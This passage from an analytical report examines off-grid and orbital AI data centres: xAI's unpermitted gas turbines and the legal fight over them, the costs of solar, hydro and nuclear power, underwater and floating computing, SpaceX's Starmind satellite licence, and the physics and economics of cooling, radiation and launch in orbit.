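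The number of turbines kept growing. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited emails from regulators that put the total at 59. By the end of that month, the company had agreed with the state to remove 69, as reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). Removing them all would take a year, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026).

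A permanent plant with 41 turbines is supposed to replace the temporary turbines. Mississippi approved its permit in March, although hundreds of people objected at public hearings, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). The state's permit board upheld that decision in November after a two-day hearing (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). But the permanent turbines are late, so the state has let the company run some of the temporary ones for five extra months.

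The US Justice Department joined the lawsuit on the company's side. It called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and claimed that the federal government could end the case on its own authority. Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on October 19. On October 30 she also denied the company's request to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean air rules. She hasn't decided whether the company broke the law, and she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an order against the turbines when she let the case proceed. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

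The NAACP says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog. Researchers using a NASA air-quality satellite estimate that emissions since February have averaged about 19 times the level anticipated in the state permit (Myers, *Study*).

On Brown's reading of the rules, the exemption the state relied on never applied. Yet more than a year after the first turbines arrived, apparently no court had ordered the company to turn them off. A permit can't do much to limit a self-powered site if the state doesn't want to enforce it, and a private lawsuit takes much longer than the five months in which a company can install 495 megawatts. But Mississippi and the federal government both wanted this data centre to run. A government that wanted to stop it would have had a strong legal basis from the first day.

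### Solar power for a 100-megawatt site

A solar array's rating is its output in full sun. Night, winter and clouds make its average output much lower, so an off-grid site needs panels rated at several times its load, plus storage or backup power for when it is dark. Forethought prices two designs by the continuous kilowatt, meaning one kilowatt supplied day and night.

The first design uses only solar panels and batteries. Supplying one kilowatt continuously takes 4.64 kilowatts of panels ($5,107), 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries ($14,000) and $1,200 of other equipment, for a total of $20,307. The panels produce an average of 28 percent of their rating, or 1.3 kilowatts, and the surplus above one kilowatt helps recharge the batteries after bad weather. The batteries hold enough energy for 80 hours without sun.

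The second design adds a gas turbine that runs about 10 percent of the time. It costs $5,590 in total: $2,975 for 3.5 kilowatts of panels, $1,500 for 12 kilowatt-hours of batteries, $562 for one kilowatt of turbine capacity, $153 for fuel and upkeep, and $400 for other equipment.

For a 100-megawatt site, every figure is 100,000 times larger. The table also includes a site that runs on gas alone, estimated from Forethought's unit costs. The estimate assumes that a turbine in constant use needs ten times as much fuel and upkeep as one that runs a tenth of the time, and it leaves out spare turbines.

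| Design for 100 MW | Panels | Batteries | Power from gas | Cost, with five years of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines alone | None | None | 100% | $0.25 billion |
| Solar with gas backup | 350 MW | 1.2 GWh | About 10% | $0.56 billion |
| Solar and batteries alone | 464 MW | 8 GWh | None | $2.0 billion |

Some of the cost gap between the two solar designs exists because Forethought assumes cheaper panels and batteries in the design with gas. At those lower prices, solar and batteries alone would still cost about $1.5 billion. Most of that money goes on batteries that the site needs only during the few worst weeks of the year.

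Using a little fuel removes most of this cost. Vernon, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, finds that the best design usually gets about 1 percent of its yearly electricity from generators. That is about 88 hours of running a year, which at typical diesel consumption would take a bit more than 2 million litres of fuel, or roughly 70 road tankers. He estimates $7,000 per kilowatt for a 100-megawatt data centre in Yuma, Arizona, or $0.7 billion in total, though his figure includes a tax credit that Forethought doesn't count. His design needs 526 megawatts of panels in sunny Yuma but 851 in San Antonio, Texas.

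Solar also takes a lot of land. This site would need 5 to 10 square kilometres, scaled down from Forethought's estimate for 100 gigawatts. A gas plant with the same output would fit on four acres, about two football pitches, according to Perri's figures.

The power system looks less expensive next to the $2.6 billion of computing hardware. It also lasts longer, so Forethought spreads the cost of everything except the computing hardware over 20 years. For each five-year generation of chips, a 100-megawatt site would then cost $3.76 billion on the grid, $3.68 billion with solar and gas, and $4.25 billion with solar and batteries alone. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much. The site with solar and batteries, which needs no fuel, would cost about 13 percent more than the one on the grid. A company that only wants cheap electricity would probably not pay that, but a company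 or state that feared losing its gas supply could afford to.

Perri is more sceptical. He says cost-effective batteries typically provide only about an hour of storage, which "doesn't really solve the issue." That may be true of the batteries developers have usually bought, but it isn't a physical limit. At Forethought's lower price, 12 hours of storage for 100 megawatts costs $150 million, about 6 percent as much as the computing hardware.

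Long, dark winters are harder, because no battery can economically store summer electricity for December. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes using surplus solar power to make hydrogen and storing it in underground salt caverns. For a 1-gigawatt site, the paper estimates that this would save $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone, or about $125 per megawatt-hour. The method would only work in places with suitable salt deposits.

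### The 2024 microgrid study, and what developers have built since

The case for off-grid solar became prominent in December 2024, when five researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids published a white paper called *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*. Stripe, a payments company, conceived the project and helped with the modelling. Paces, which helps energy developers find sites, searched the US Southwest for all the land that could hold a solar microgrid with gas backup. Scale Microgrids, which develops small private grids, calculated the levelised cost of energy (the lifetime cost of a power system divided by all the electricity it produces).

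pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* reports researchers' finding that a microgrid that gets 44 percent of its electricity from solar would cost nearly the same per unit of energy as an off-grid gas turbine. One that gets 90 percent from solar would cost more, but significantly less than Microsoft had agreed to pay for power from the restarted Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The researchers thought such a site could be running in about two years.

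The researchers found enough land for 1,200 gigawatts. Analysts they cited expected AI to need between 30 and 300 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it for training. All the land was close to a gas pipeline, and private owners held 95 percent of the parcels. They wrote that with diesel generators as backup, "you can build almost anywhere with good sun."

They found 44 percent solar competitive with gas, while the table above has solar costing more than twice as much, mainly because of the number of years over which costs are spread. Over five years, Forethought's design with gas backup costs $128 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $57 for gas alone on the same assumptions. Over 20 years, the figures fall to about $35 and $40, because sunlight, unlike gas, is free. These figures leave out interest and replacement batteries, both of which would make solar less competitive. Whether solar can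 compete therefore depends a great deal on how long the owner expects to use the site.

Two of the three firms also had a commercial interest in the answer. In a later article, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, Baranko, Campbell and colleagues (2025) urged large cloud companies to challenge "outdated assumptions about cost, reliability, and feasibility."

Few companies seem to have followed this advice at scale. The cloud company Crusoe has worked with Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, and the solar company Erthos to build an off-grid solar and battery system, but Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes it as suited to smaller data centres. The private plants in Cleanview's first count run mainly on gas. Speed is probably much of the reason, since a company that can get trailer-mounted turbines doesn't have to wait two years. Solar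 should become more attractive if turbines stay scarce. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, a preprint that compares grid and off-grid designs across the continental United States, argues that companies' current power plans overlook likely delays in getting both grid connections and gas turbines.

### Hydro, geothermal and nuclear power

Cordova, Alaska, a town of about 2,600 people, has its own small grid, which runs mostly on hydropower. Its electric cooperative worked with the company Greensparc to install a 170-kilowatt data centre inside the Humpback Creek hydroelectric plant, about 20 feet from the generators. Cold meltwater helps cool the servers.

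The pilot uses electricity that would otherwise go to waste. Between 20 and 25 percent of Cordova's hydropower goes unused each year (O'Neil, 2026, *In Alaska, a Data Center Inside a Power Plant, Inside a Microgrid*). The river runs low in winter, so the data centre will probably need some diesel then. Internet access is also expensive and less reliable in Alaska, where data often arrives by satellite, microwave link or very long fibre cables.

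Cordova's 170-kilowatt project is tiny by industry standards, but that much power could run about 16 servers with eight H100s each. By the estimate in the previous section, those servers could answer everyday questions for more than 600,000 people. The cooperative uses its pilot for utility controls and local businesses, but many remote dams, mines and factories have 170 kilowatts to spare.

Off-grid hydropower can't expand very far, because a developer needs a suitable river and usually an existing plant. Geothermal plants run day and night but need hot rock that is shallow enough to reach affordably. Google buys geothermal power in Nevada from the start-up Fervo, but receives it through the public grid.

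Small nuclear reactors could in principle power an isolated site for years on one load of fuel. Troutman Pepper Locke describes them as not yet fully commercial, and Google and the reactor developer Kairos Power agreed in 2024 to aim for a first reactor by 2030. The Three Mile Island restart involves a conventional reactor that also supplies the grid. A nuclear site would not need pipelines, but it would need a reactor licence and fuel that governments track closely, so it might well be the easiest kind of off-grid site for a government to control.

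### Under the sea and on top of it

Microsoft ran the best-known test of underwater computing, Project Natick. In 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers about 35 metres to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen to prevent corrosion, and pumps pushed seawater through radiators behind the racks to carry away the heat. A cable from the islands supplied electricity and data.

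Microsoft raised the cylinder after two years and reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Underwater, 6 of 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 on land. With so few failures, the true rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 times the rate underwater. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen helped, as did having no people around to bump into things. These were ordinary servers, so AI chips that run much hotter might not do as well. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the project and had no underwater data centres.

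The Chinese company Highlander placed its first commercial module off the island of Hainan in 2023 and added one with more than 400 servers for AI work in 2025. These modules take their power from shore. In October 2025, Highlander finished the first stage of another site near Shanghai, with 2.3 megawatts of a planned 24. An offshore wind farm is meant to supply more than 95 percent of the site's electricity by cable, and the rest comes from land. Even at full size, the site would hold only about 17,000 H100s.

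Seawater cooling doesn't save much electricity. Specialised AI sites on land already use only about 14 percent more electricity than their computing equipment does, so even cooling that used no electricity could cut the total by at most 12 percent. The operator also has to raise a sealed container from the seabed to make repairs.

Panthalassa, an American start-up, is developing large steel floats that drift in the open ocean, where waves force water through a turbine inside each float. The electricity would power AI chips on board, seawater would cool them, and a satellite link would carry requests and answers. The company tested a prototype off Washington State in 2024. It planned to put pilot floats with computers in the northern Pacific in 2026 and to start selling computing in 2027.

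An ordinary satellite connection can carry the text a server produces, so the data link isn't the main obstacle for such a float. The company has yet to show that its machines can survive years of storms and salt water at a price that competes with a gas turbine in Texas. If they can, the floats would need neither fuel nor land, which would make them the closest thing on Earth to an orbital data centre, although ships could still reach them.

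### What an off-grid site still needs from outside

A data centre that runs without the grid depends on several other suppliers instead. A gas-powered site needs a constant supply from its pipeline, and most sites could store only enough backup fuel for a few days. A solar-powered site with gas backup is much harder to disrupt, because if its pipeline closed, it would still run on most days and slow down or stop during bad weather. A site with only solar panels and batteries needs no fuel, but its developer has to acquire several square kilometres of land.

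The permits a site needs also depend on its design. Gas turbines need air permits, as xAI has found, while solar panels produce no emissions to regulate. A solar site may still need permits for land use, construction and stormwater. The Texas permit pause would therefore also have delayed a new solar site whose developer still needed one of those permits.

Every site that serves customers needs a data link. COMPASS Research Consortium points out that transmitting information costs less than transmitting electricity, so developers can move computing to remote gas fields and deserts. Perri says developers still prefer to put AI data centres near cities, where there is plenty of fibre. A remote site may have only one or two cables, so its link could be easier to cut than a city site's.

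Data centre hardware needs constant maintenance. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, according to Forethought. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt site with 69,000 chips would have about 33 failures a day. Turbines also need servicing. Whitney Switzer, who runs a data centre development company, told Troutman Pepper Locke that off-grid developers could struggle to find transformers and skilled technicians. She said only a couple of companies make proven equipment for generating power from gas.

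Chips are the most expensive thing an off-grid site has to buy. Without new ones, the site would lose computing capacity only slowly, as a satellite fleet would, and its ageing chips could still run any model that fits in their memory.

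## Can AI models run on satellites at a competitive cost?

A few satellites have run AI models in orbit, but only on a handful of chips. Cost is the main obstacle to doing more. At the present launch price of about $1,500 a kilogram, a large orbital data centre would cost more than twice as much as one on the ground. Forethought estimates that the two would cost about the same at $100 a kilogram. SpaceX could probably reach that price only by reusing both stages of its Starship rocket many times. Cooling looks manageable, though critics often treat it as the fatal problem. Chip failures are harder to judge, because nobody has run large numbers of AI chips in space for years at a time.

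### What has flown so far

In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 and used the chip to run a version of Google's Gemini (WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). China's Three-Body satellites have run Alibaba's Qwen3, and China put another computing satellite, Supercomputing-1, into orbit in September 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*).

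Google followed on October 1 with a prototype for Project Suncatcher, its plan to fly computing satellites in tight clusters linked by laser. Project lead Travis Beals confirmed the launch in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). Google built the satellite with the satellite imaging company Planet. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centres. At the end of the month, Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, reported the first answer from a chip of this class in orbit. The team had asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 for a haiku about being in space, and the reply came down as the satellite passed Svalbard, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026).

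The satellite generates up to 1 kilowatt and can run only one of its TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes. WXXI News puts the limit at 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Google plans to run the mission for a year and to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser link between them. Beals called the prototype "a very minimal test", which seems fair. Google's and Starcloud's satellites together carry five AI chips, fewer than an ordinary server has.

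### The licence for a million satellites

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, gave it conditional permission to launch up to one million computing satellites under the name Starmind. Under the order, DA 26-1273, SpaceX must have its first satellite in service by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 in 2038 and the full number in 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). It loses the authorisation if it misses these dates. The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. SpaceX hopes to start much sooner than the order requires, perhaps in 2028.

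Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across with its panels open, wider than a Boeing 747. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a central rack of computers between a large solar array, which generates up to 250 kilowatts, and a smaller set of radiators. Tom's Hardware gives the computing load of the first design, AI1, as 120 kilowatts, enough to run about 95 H100s and their supporting equipment. The chips' combined memory could hold Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, at full precision. By the earlier estimates for servers on the ground, one satellite could answer everyday questions for nearly half a million people. A million satellites would have a computing load of 120 gigawatts, four times the power that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need.

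SpaceX doesn't yet have full permission to use most of the orbits it wants. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that SpaceX plans to place 998,240 satellites at four levels between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. New Atlas gives a wider range that starts at 500 kilometres. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. SpaceX must apply for a licence change and submit a final debris plan before it deploys any above that height, according to IBTimes UK. The iXBT article describes a narrower condition that applies only to satellites SpaceX doesn't intend to burn up in the atmosphere.

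Disposal matters more at these heights because the air is so thin. A dead satellite below 600 kilometres usually falls back to Earth within several years, but one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for a thousand years. SpaceX had asked to move some old satellites into higher orbits around Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC wanted more evidence before it would agree. Satellites that burn up in the atmosphere also leave pollution. Forethought estimates that satellites with 100 gigawatts of computing would leave 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere as the large constellations that companies now plan, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

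The licence is also weak evidence of how many satellites SpaceX will launch. Only about 17,000 satellites exist now, and operators often ask for more than they intend to build so that they can change the design later, according to a Reuters report carried in HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink internet satellites and has just over 11,000. Amazon, which is building a rival internet constellation, and other critics argued that the full deployment could take centuries. It would take 400 years at the rate SpaceX launched Starlink satellites in 2025, roughly 2,500 a year. SpaceX is counting on a much larger rocket to launch them faster.

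### Power from near-constant sunlight

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit enters Earth's shadow about 16 times a day. A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit mostly avoids the shadow. It passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, and its orbital plane rotates once a year, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun. Forethought assumes that solar panels in such an orbit average 95 percent of their full output.

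Sunlight is also stronger above the atmosphere, at 1,361 watts per square metre compared with the 1,000 that manufacturers use to rate panels on Earth. A panel that averages 28 percent of its rating in a sunny place on the ground would therefore produce about 4.6 times as much energy in orbit. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, claims up to eight times as much, which can also be right if the panel on the ground is at a cloudier site and averages only 16 percent of its rating.

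But the panels wear out faster. Traditional space-grade solar cells last for 15 years or more but cost $50 to $100 a watt. Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells that cost less than 50 cents a watt, and Forethought assumes that these lose 8 percent of their output each year. After five years, they would produce 66 percent of their original output. To still have one continuous kilowatt by then, the operator has to launch about 1.6 kilowatts of panels.

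In a design like Starlink's, those panels cost $1,198 and weigh 17.6 kilograms. Launching them at $250 a kilogram adds $4,390, for a total of about $5,590, almost exactly what Forethought's solar and gas design costs on the ground. At today's launch price, the total would be about $27,500, nearly five times as much. A site on Earth that uses only solar and batteries costs $20,307 per continuous kilowatt, so space would be cheaper if launch prices fell below about $1,090 a kilogram. These comparisons somewhat understate the relative cost of space, because equipment on the ground can last 20 years and the panels in orbit last only five.

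Not all Starmind satellites would get constant sunlight. New Atlas reports that SpaceX plans to use both sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the tilted orbits would spend up to about a third of each circuit in shadow. They would need heavy batteries that can survive roughly 30,000 charges in five years, or they would have to stop computing while in shadow.

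### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away, but in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of

$$P = 2\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - P_{\text{absorbed}}$$

watts per square metre. Here $\varepsilon$ is how well the surface emits infrared (0.92 for the white paint Forethought chose), $\sigma$ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The absorbed part is heat that the panel picks up from the Sun and Earth.

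At 20 °C the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633. The net loss rises to 866 at 40 °C and 1,485 at 80 °C. A megawatt of computing would therefore need about 1,150 square metres of radiator at 40 °C, somewhat less than the area of an Olympic swimming pool.

Forethought slightly overestimates how much heat each square metre of radiator gets rid of, because it assumes that the paint absorbs only 9 percent of the infrared coming from Earth, as it does with sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. If the paint absorbs 92 percent instead, each square metre gets rid of about 48 watts less, which leaves 585 watts at 20 °C. The radiators would then need to be perhaps 8 percent larger, which makes little difference overall.

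A radiator's weight matters more than its area. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram at 20 °C and 360 at 40 °C, partly because computers can tolerate warmer radiators than the space station's. NASA's ground tests of carbon panels imply roughly 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system. But nobody has flown radiators this light at the size a data centre needs, and Beals told WXXI News that radiators are among the heaviest parts of Google's prototype.

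New Atlas reports that a Starmind satellite, which generates up to 250 kilowatts, has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. If all of that power became heat in the computers, each square metre would have to shed 2,270 watts, which by the formula requires a radiator temperature of about 115 °C. That is too hot for ordinary liquid cooling, because the coolant has to be cooler than the chips, and modern AI chips automatically slow down at around 85 °C. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C.

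At the 120-kilowatt computing load, each square metre of radiator has to get rid of 1,090 watts, which needs a temperature of 51 to 56 °C, depending on how much sunlight and heat from Earth the panel absorbs. New Atlas reports that the radiators stay edge-on to the Sun, so the lower end is more likely. This is feasible but leaves little capacity to cool other equipment.

There are probably several reasons for the other 130 kilowatts of solar power. On Forethought's assumptions, panels that produce 250 kilowatts when new would produce only 165 after five years, and satellites in the tilted orbits need extra power in sunlight to charge their batteries. The radiators don't have to shed power that the satellite doesn't draw. The calculation might not hold if 110 square metres is the combined area of both faces, because the radiators would then need to run at about 110 °C even with a 120-kilowatt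 load.

### Radiation at the heights SpaceX wants

Radiation damages satellites in two ways. It gradually wears out chips, and it also flips individual bits in their memory.

Radiation damages chips gradually, and engineers measure the absorbed dose in rads. At 550 kilometres, behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. When Google put one of its TPUs in a proton beam, the memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but the chip had no permanent faults at 15,000. NASA found no permanent failures in Nvidia chips at 6,000. The five-year dose at 550 kilometres is comfortably below all these levels, though the tests covered only a few chips.

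Most Starmind satellites would fly higher than that. The dose rises about tenfold for every 300 kilometres at these altitudes, according to Forethought. By that rule, a satellite at 686 kilometres would receive about 2,100 rads in five years, close to the dose at which the memory in Google's test first showed irregularities. One at 1,002 kilometres would receive about 24,000 rads, passing the highest dose in Google's test after about three years. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within one or two years, even with shielding.

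SpaceX could add thicker shielding against radiation. Forethought estimates that a 20-millimetre shell would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 a kilogram, compared with roughly $9 million for the chips inside. New Atlas describes the Starmind computers as radiation-hardened, so SpaceX evidently expects radiation to be a problem. But most of the encouraging evidence about radiation comes from calculations for a lower orbit than the one SpaceX mainly wants to use.

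Bit flips are a smaller problem, at least for inference. An H100 in low orbit would have hundreds a day, but standard error-correcting memory repairs almost all of them. Forethought estimates each chip would have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year. Google measured about one uncorrectable error per 10 million requests on its TPU. A wrong value during inference spoils one answer at worst, and the operator can reload the weights. During training, an unnoticed error could end up in the model, so developers would have to check more carefully.

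### Chips that nobody can replace

When a chip fails in orbit, the money spent on its share of the panels, radiators and launch is also wasted. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, or about 38 percent over five years, and therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips.

The 9 percent annual failure rate comes from Meta's H100 cluster on Earth. The cluster had 419 failures in 54 days. At that pace, a year's failures would equal about 17 percent of the number of chips, so the 9 percent presumably counts only failures of the chips and their memory. The rate in orbit could be well above or below 9 percent. Some of the failures it counts may need only a restart, which an operator can do from the ground, but Meta's chips didn't have to survive a rocket launch or years of radiation.

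If chips failed at 17 percent a year in orbit and 9 percent on the ground, the share of original computing lost after five years would be 23 percentage points higher in orbit. Replacing that extra loss would cost about $6 billion per gigawatt in chips alone, at Forethought's prices. Google's prototype is due to run only four chips for a year, so it won't settle whether chips fail faster in orbit.

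Collisions could destroy whole satellites. Starlink has had no confirmed failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years, though its satellites already make over 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. Forethought argues that adding orbital data centres doesn't raise the risk to each satellite. That is reasonable for natural dust and rock but doubtful for collisions between satellites, because each satellite has to avoid more of the others as their number grows. In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office listed collisions, along with heat, among the main challenges for orbital data centres. SpaceX promises to test new satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, so that any that arrive broken would fall back to Earth quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*.

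### Why satellites suit inference better than training

A Starmind satellite could hold a whole model and answer requests on its own. Sending the text would take only a few megabits a second, and the signal takes a few milliseconds to reach the ground from low orbit. Starcloud and another start-up, Cowboy Space, also expect to run inference on individual satellites.

In its notice asking for public comment, the FCC (2026) described Starmind as relying mainly on laser links among its own satellites and to the Starlink network, with radio bands as a supplement. Laser links between satellites are slow compared with the connections in a data centre. Commercial ones now carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, while the outside connections of one GB200 rack carry nearly 300 times as much as the fastest of these. Ordinary training across many satellites is therefore impractical.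 The Vanguard USA cites reporting that SpaceX's satellites will orbit too far apart to share work effectively.

Google proposes flying satellites a kilometre or less apart. At that distance, it thinks each pair of lasers could carry 1 to 2 terabits a second. That would still be well short of the GB200 rack's bandwidth, and the satellites would have to hold formation very precisely. Starcloud's long-term plan avoids the problem by docking 40-megawatt modules to a single large structure, but nobody has tried assembly in space on that scale.

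Forethought concludes that early orbital data centres will do only inference. This is sound for ordinary training but less certain for low-communication training, whose occasional data exchanges would fit easily within a 100-gigabit link. Twenty satellites like AI1 would have more computing power than the sites that trained Covenant-72B. A government therefore shouldn't assume that satellites can never train a model, although training a leading model on them would be much harder than running one.

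### What a gigawatt in orbit would cost

Forethought compares the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing across three orbital designs and the three ground-based designs priced earlier. The chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in every design. The last column is calculated from Forethought's totals.

| Data centre | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years | Compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
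| On the grid | None | $37.6 billion | Same |
| Off-grid, solar and gas | None | $36.8 billion | 2% less |
| Off-grid, solar and batteries | None | $42.5 billion | 13% more |
| Orbital, cautious case | $250 | $48.2 billion | 28% more |
| Orbital, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion | 7% less |
| Orbital, optimistic case | $50 | $30.3 billion | 19% less |

At today's launch price, a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost around $100 billion. This figure extends the cautious case and assumes about 41,000 tonnes of equipment, the weight implied by Forethought's estimates of how many launches a gigawatt needs.

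The orbital cases differ in assumed server weight as well as launch price. The middle case assumes that servers for space weigh 17 percent less than servers on Earth, and the optimistic case assumes 54 percent less. That may be realistic, since a satellite doesn't need heavy steel racks, but nobody mass-produces such servers yet.

The middle case is only $2.6 billion cheaper than the grid, so small changes would reverse the result. A 10 percent increase in server prices to make them fit for space would erase the advantage. Heavier radiators would have a similar effect. Forethought cites pessimistic estimates in which radiators make up 60 percent of a satellite's weight, and calculates that using the space station's 1990s radiator design would add $3.5 billion in the middle case. That figure seems to be based on those radiators running warmer than they do on the station. At their actual 13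 watts per kilogram, they would weigh about 77,000 tonnes per gigawatt and add roughly $7 billion.

The more sceptical analyses mostly disagree with Forethought about how soon launches will become cheap. Forethought bases its launch price on the cost of the rocket. A Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly, so throwing away both stages on every flight costs about $475 a kilogram. Reusing only the booster, the lower stage, ten times would cut this to $228. If both stages fly ten times, each flight costs $14 million and carries 150 tonnes, or $93 a kilogram. If both fly 25 times and operating costs fall slightly, the cost drops to $51 a kilogram.

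Google's Suncatcher researchers instead base their projection on how SpaceX's costs have fallen as it gained experience. In an October 2026 analysis, they estimated that Starship would need to fly 1,800 times to match the cost reductions of the company's earlier rockets. That would take over 12 years at the 145 flights a year that US regulators currently allow from Starship's launch sites. Google is designing its system to make economic sense in the 2030s.

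Reusing a booster ten times is well within SpaceX's experience, since its Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times and one has flown more than 30 times. Nobody has cheaply reused an upper stage, which comes back at much higher speed. The Space Shuttle flew repeatedly, but it needed so much work between flights that it never became cheap. Forethought's lower prices therefore depend on the least proven part of the rocket, and the higher estimate of 1,800 flights suggests those prices may take longer to arrive.

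Forethought's launch figures are also SpaceX's own costs, not the prices its customers would pay. As long as no competitor has a similar rocket, SpaceX could charge Google or Starcloud much more. Orbital computing might then be competitive for SpaceX's own AI business years before it is for anyone else.

A company could still choose orbit if it cost more than the grid. At a launch price of $250 a kilogram, which SpaceX could reach by reusing only the booster, orbital computing would cost 28 percent more than a site on the grid and 13 percent more than an off-grid site with solar and batteries. A company that couldn't get permits on the ground, or that particularly wanted to avoid depending on local authorities, might well accept the extra cost.

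### How many rockets would it take?

The number of flights depends heavily on what counts as a gigawatt. Suppose each satellite weighs 4 tonnes and counts for the full 250 kilowatts its panels can produce. A gigawatt would then take 4,000 satellites weighing 16,000 tonnes in total, which Starship could launch in about 107 flights.

Forethought's slow scenario uses 1,095 flights to launch about 4 gigawatts, or 274 flights per gigawatt. Most of the gap between this and the lower figure of 107 flights disappears if only each satellite's 120 kilowatts of computing are counted. A gigawatt would then take about 8,300 satellites, weighing 33,000 tonnes in total, and 222 flights. The rest of the gap probably comes from heavier servers and radiators and from spare capacity to make up for failed chips. The lower figure is not very plausible, since it would require the whole satellite to weigh 16 kilograms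 per kilowatt, and Forethought's solar panels alone weigh 17.6. Satellites this large may also fill the rocket's cargo space before they reach its weight limit, in which case even 222 flights would be too few.

If each satellite weighs the same 4 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 2,700 flights to launch the 100,000 that its licence requires by 2035. At 145 flights a year, that would take 18 years. Because each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit would take about 5,300 replacement flights a year, or 15 a day.

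### Where Starship stands

Starship had flown 11 times by May 2026, according to a study Forethought published that month. SpaceX had caught several returning boosters with the mechanical arms on its launch tower and had reused one. It had not yet caught the upper stage, which is also called Starship, and Elon Musk regarded a reusable heat shield as the biggest remaining problem.

SpaceX has since passed one of those milestones. Starship made another test flight from Texas on November 13. The Los Angeles Times reported that by the time the FCC approved Starmind, the tower had also caught an upper stage in midair, apparently on that flight. The booster had exploded a day earlier, so SpaceX didn't catch both stages, as it had wanted. It now has to show that it can refly a caught upper stage soon and without expensive repairs, because the $93 estimate depends on doing that ten times.

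No other company or country is close. China's Long March 9, which should lift 150 tonnes, is due to first fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company shelved its work on reusing the upper stage.

In Forethought's fast scenario, Starship achieves rapid reuse by 2027, flies more than 10,000 times a year from 2028 and puts up to 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit by the end of 2030. That timetable looks very optimistic after a test flight in which the booster exploded. In the slow scenario, rapid reuse arrives in mid-2030 and about 4 gigawatts reach orbit during 2031, when data centres on the ground may have added 100 gigawatts. Even the slow scenario requires regulators to allow over seven times as many flights as they do now. Forethought estimates that SpaceX could launch only about half a gigawatt of computing a year under the present limit, roughly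 half the computing capacity of the New Carlisle data centre.

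## Could outsiders find such sites and tell what they are doing?

Outsiders can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, unless someone has tried hard to hide them, and can often estimate their computing power fairly well. They can rarely tell what the chips are computing. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. A site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's records, but its solar panels or turbines are visible from above. Orbital data centres are easier to find than any building, though outsiders can't see what they compute either.

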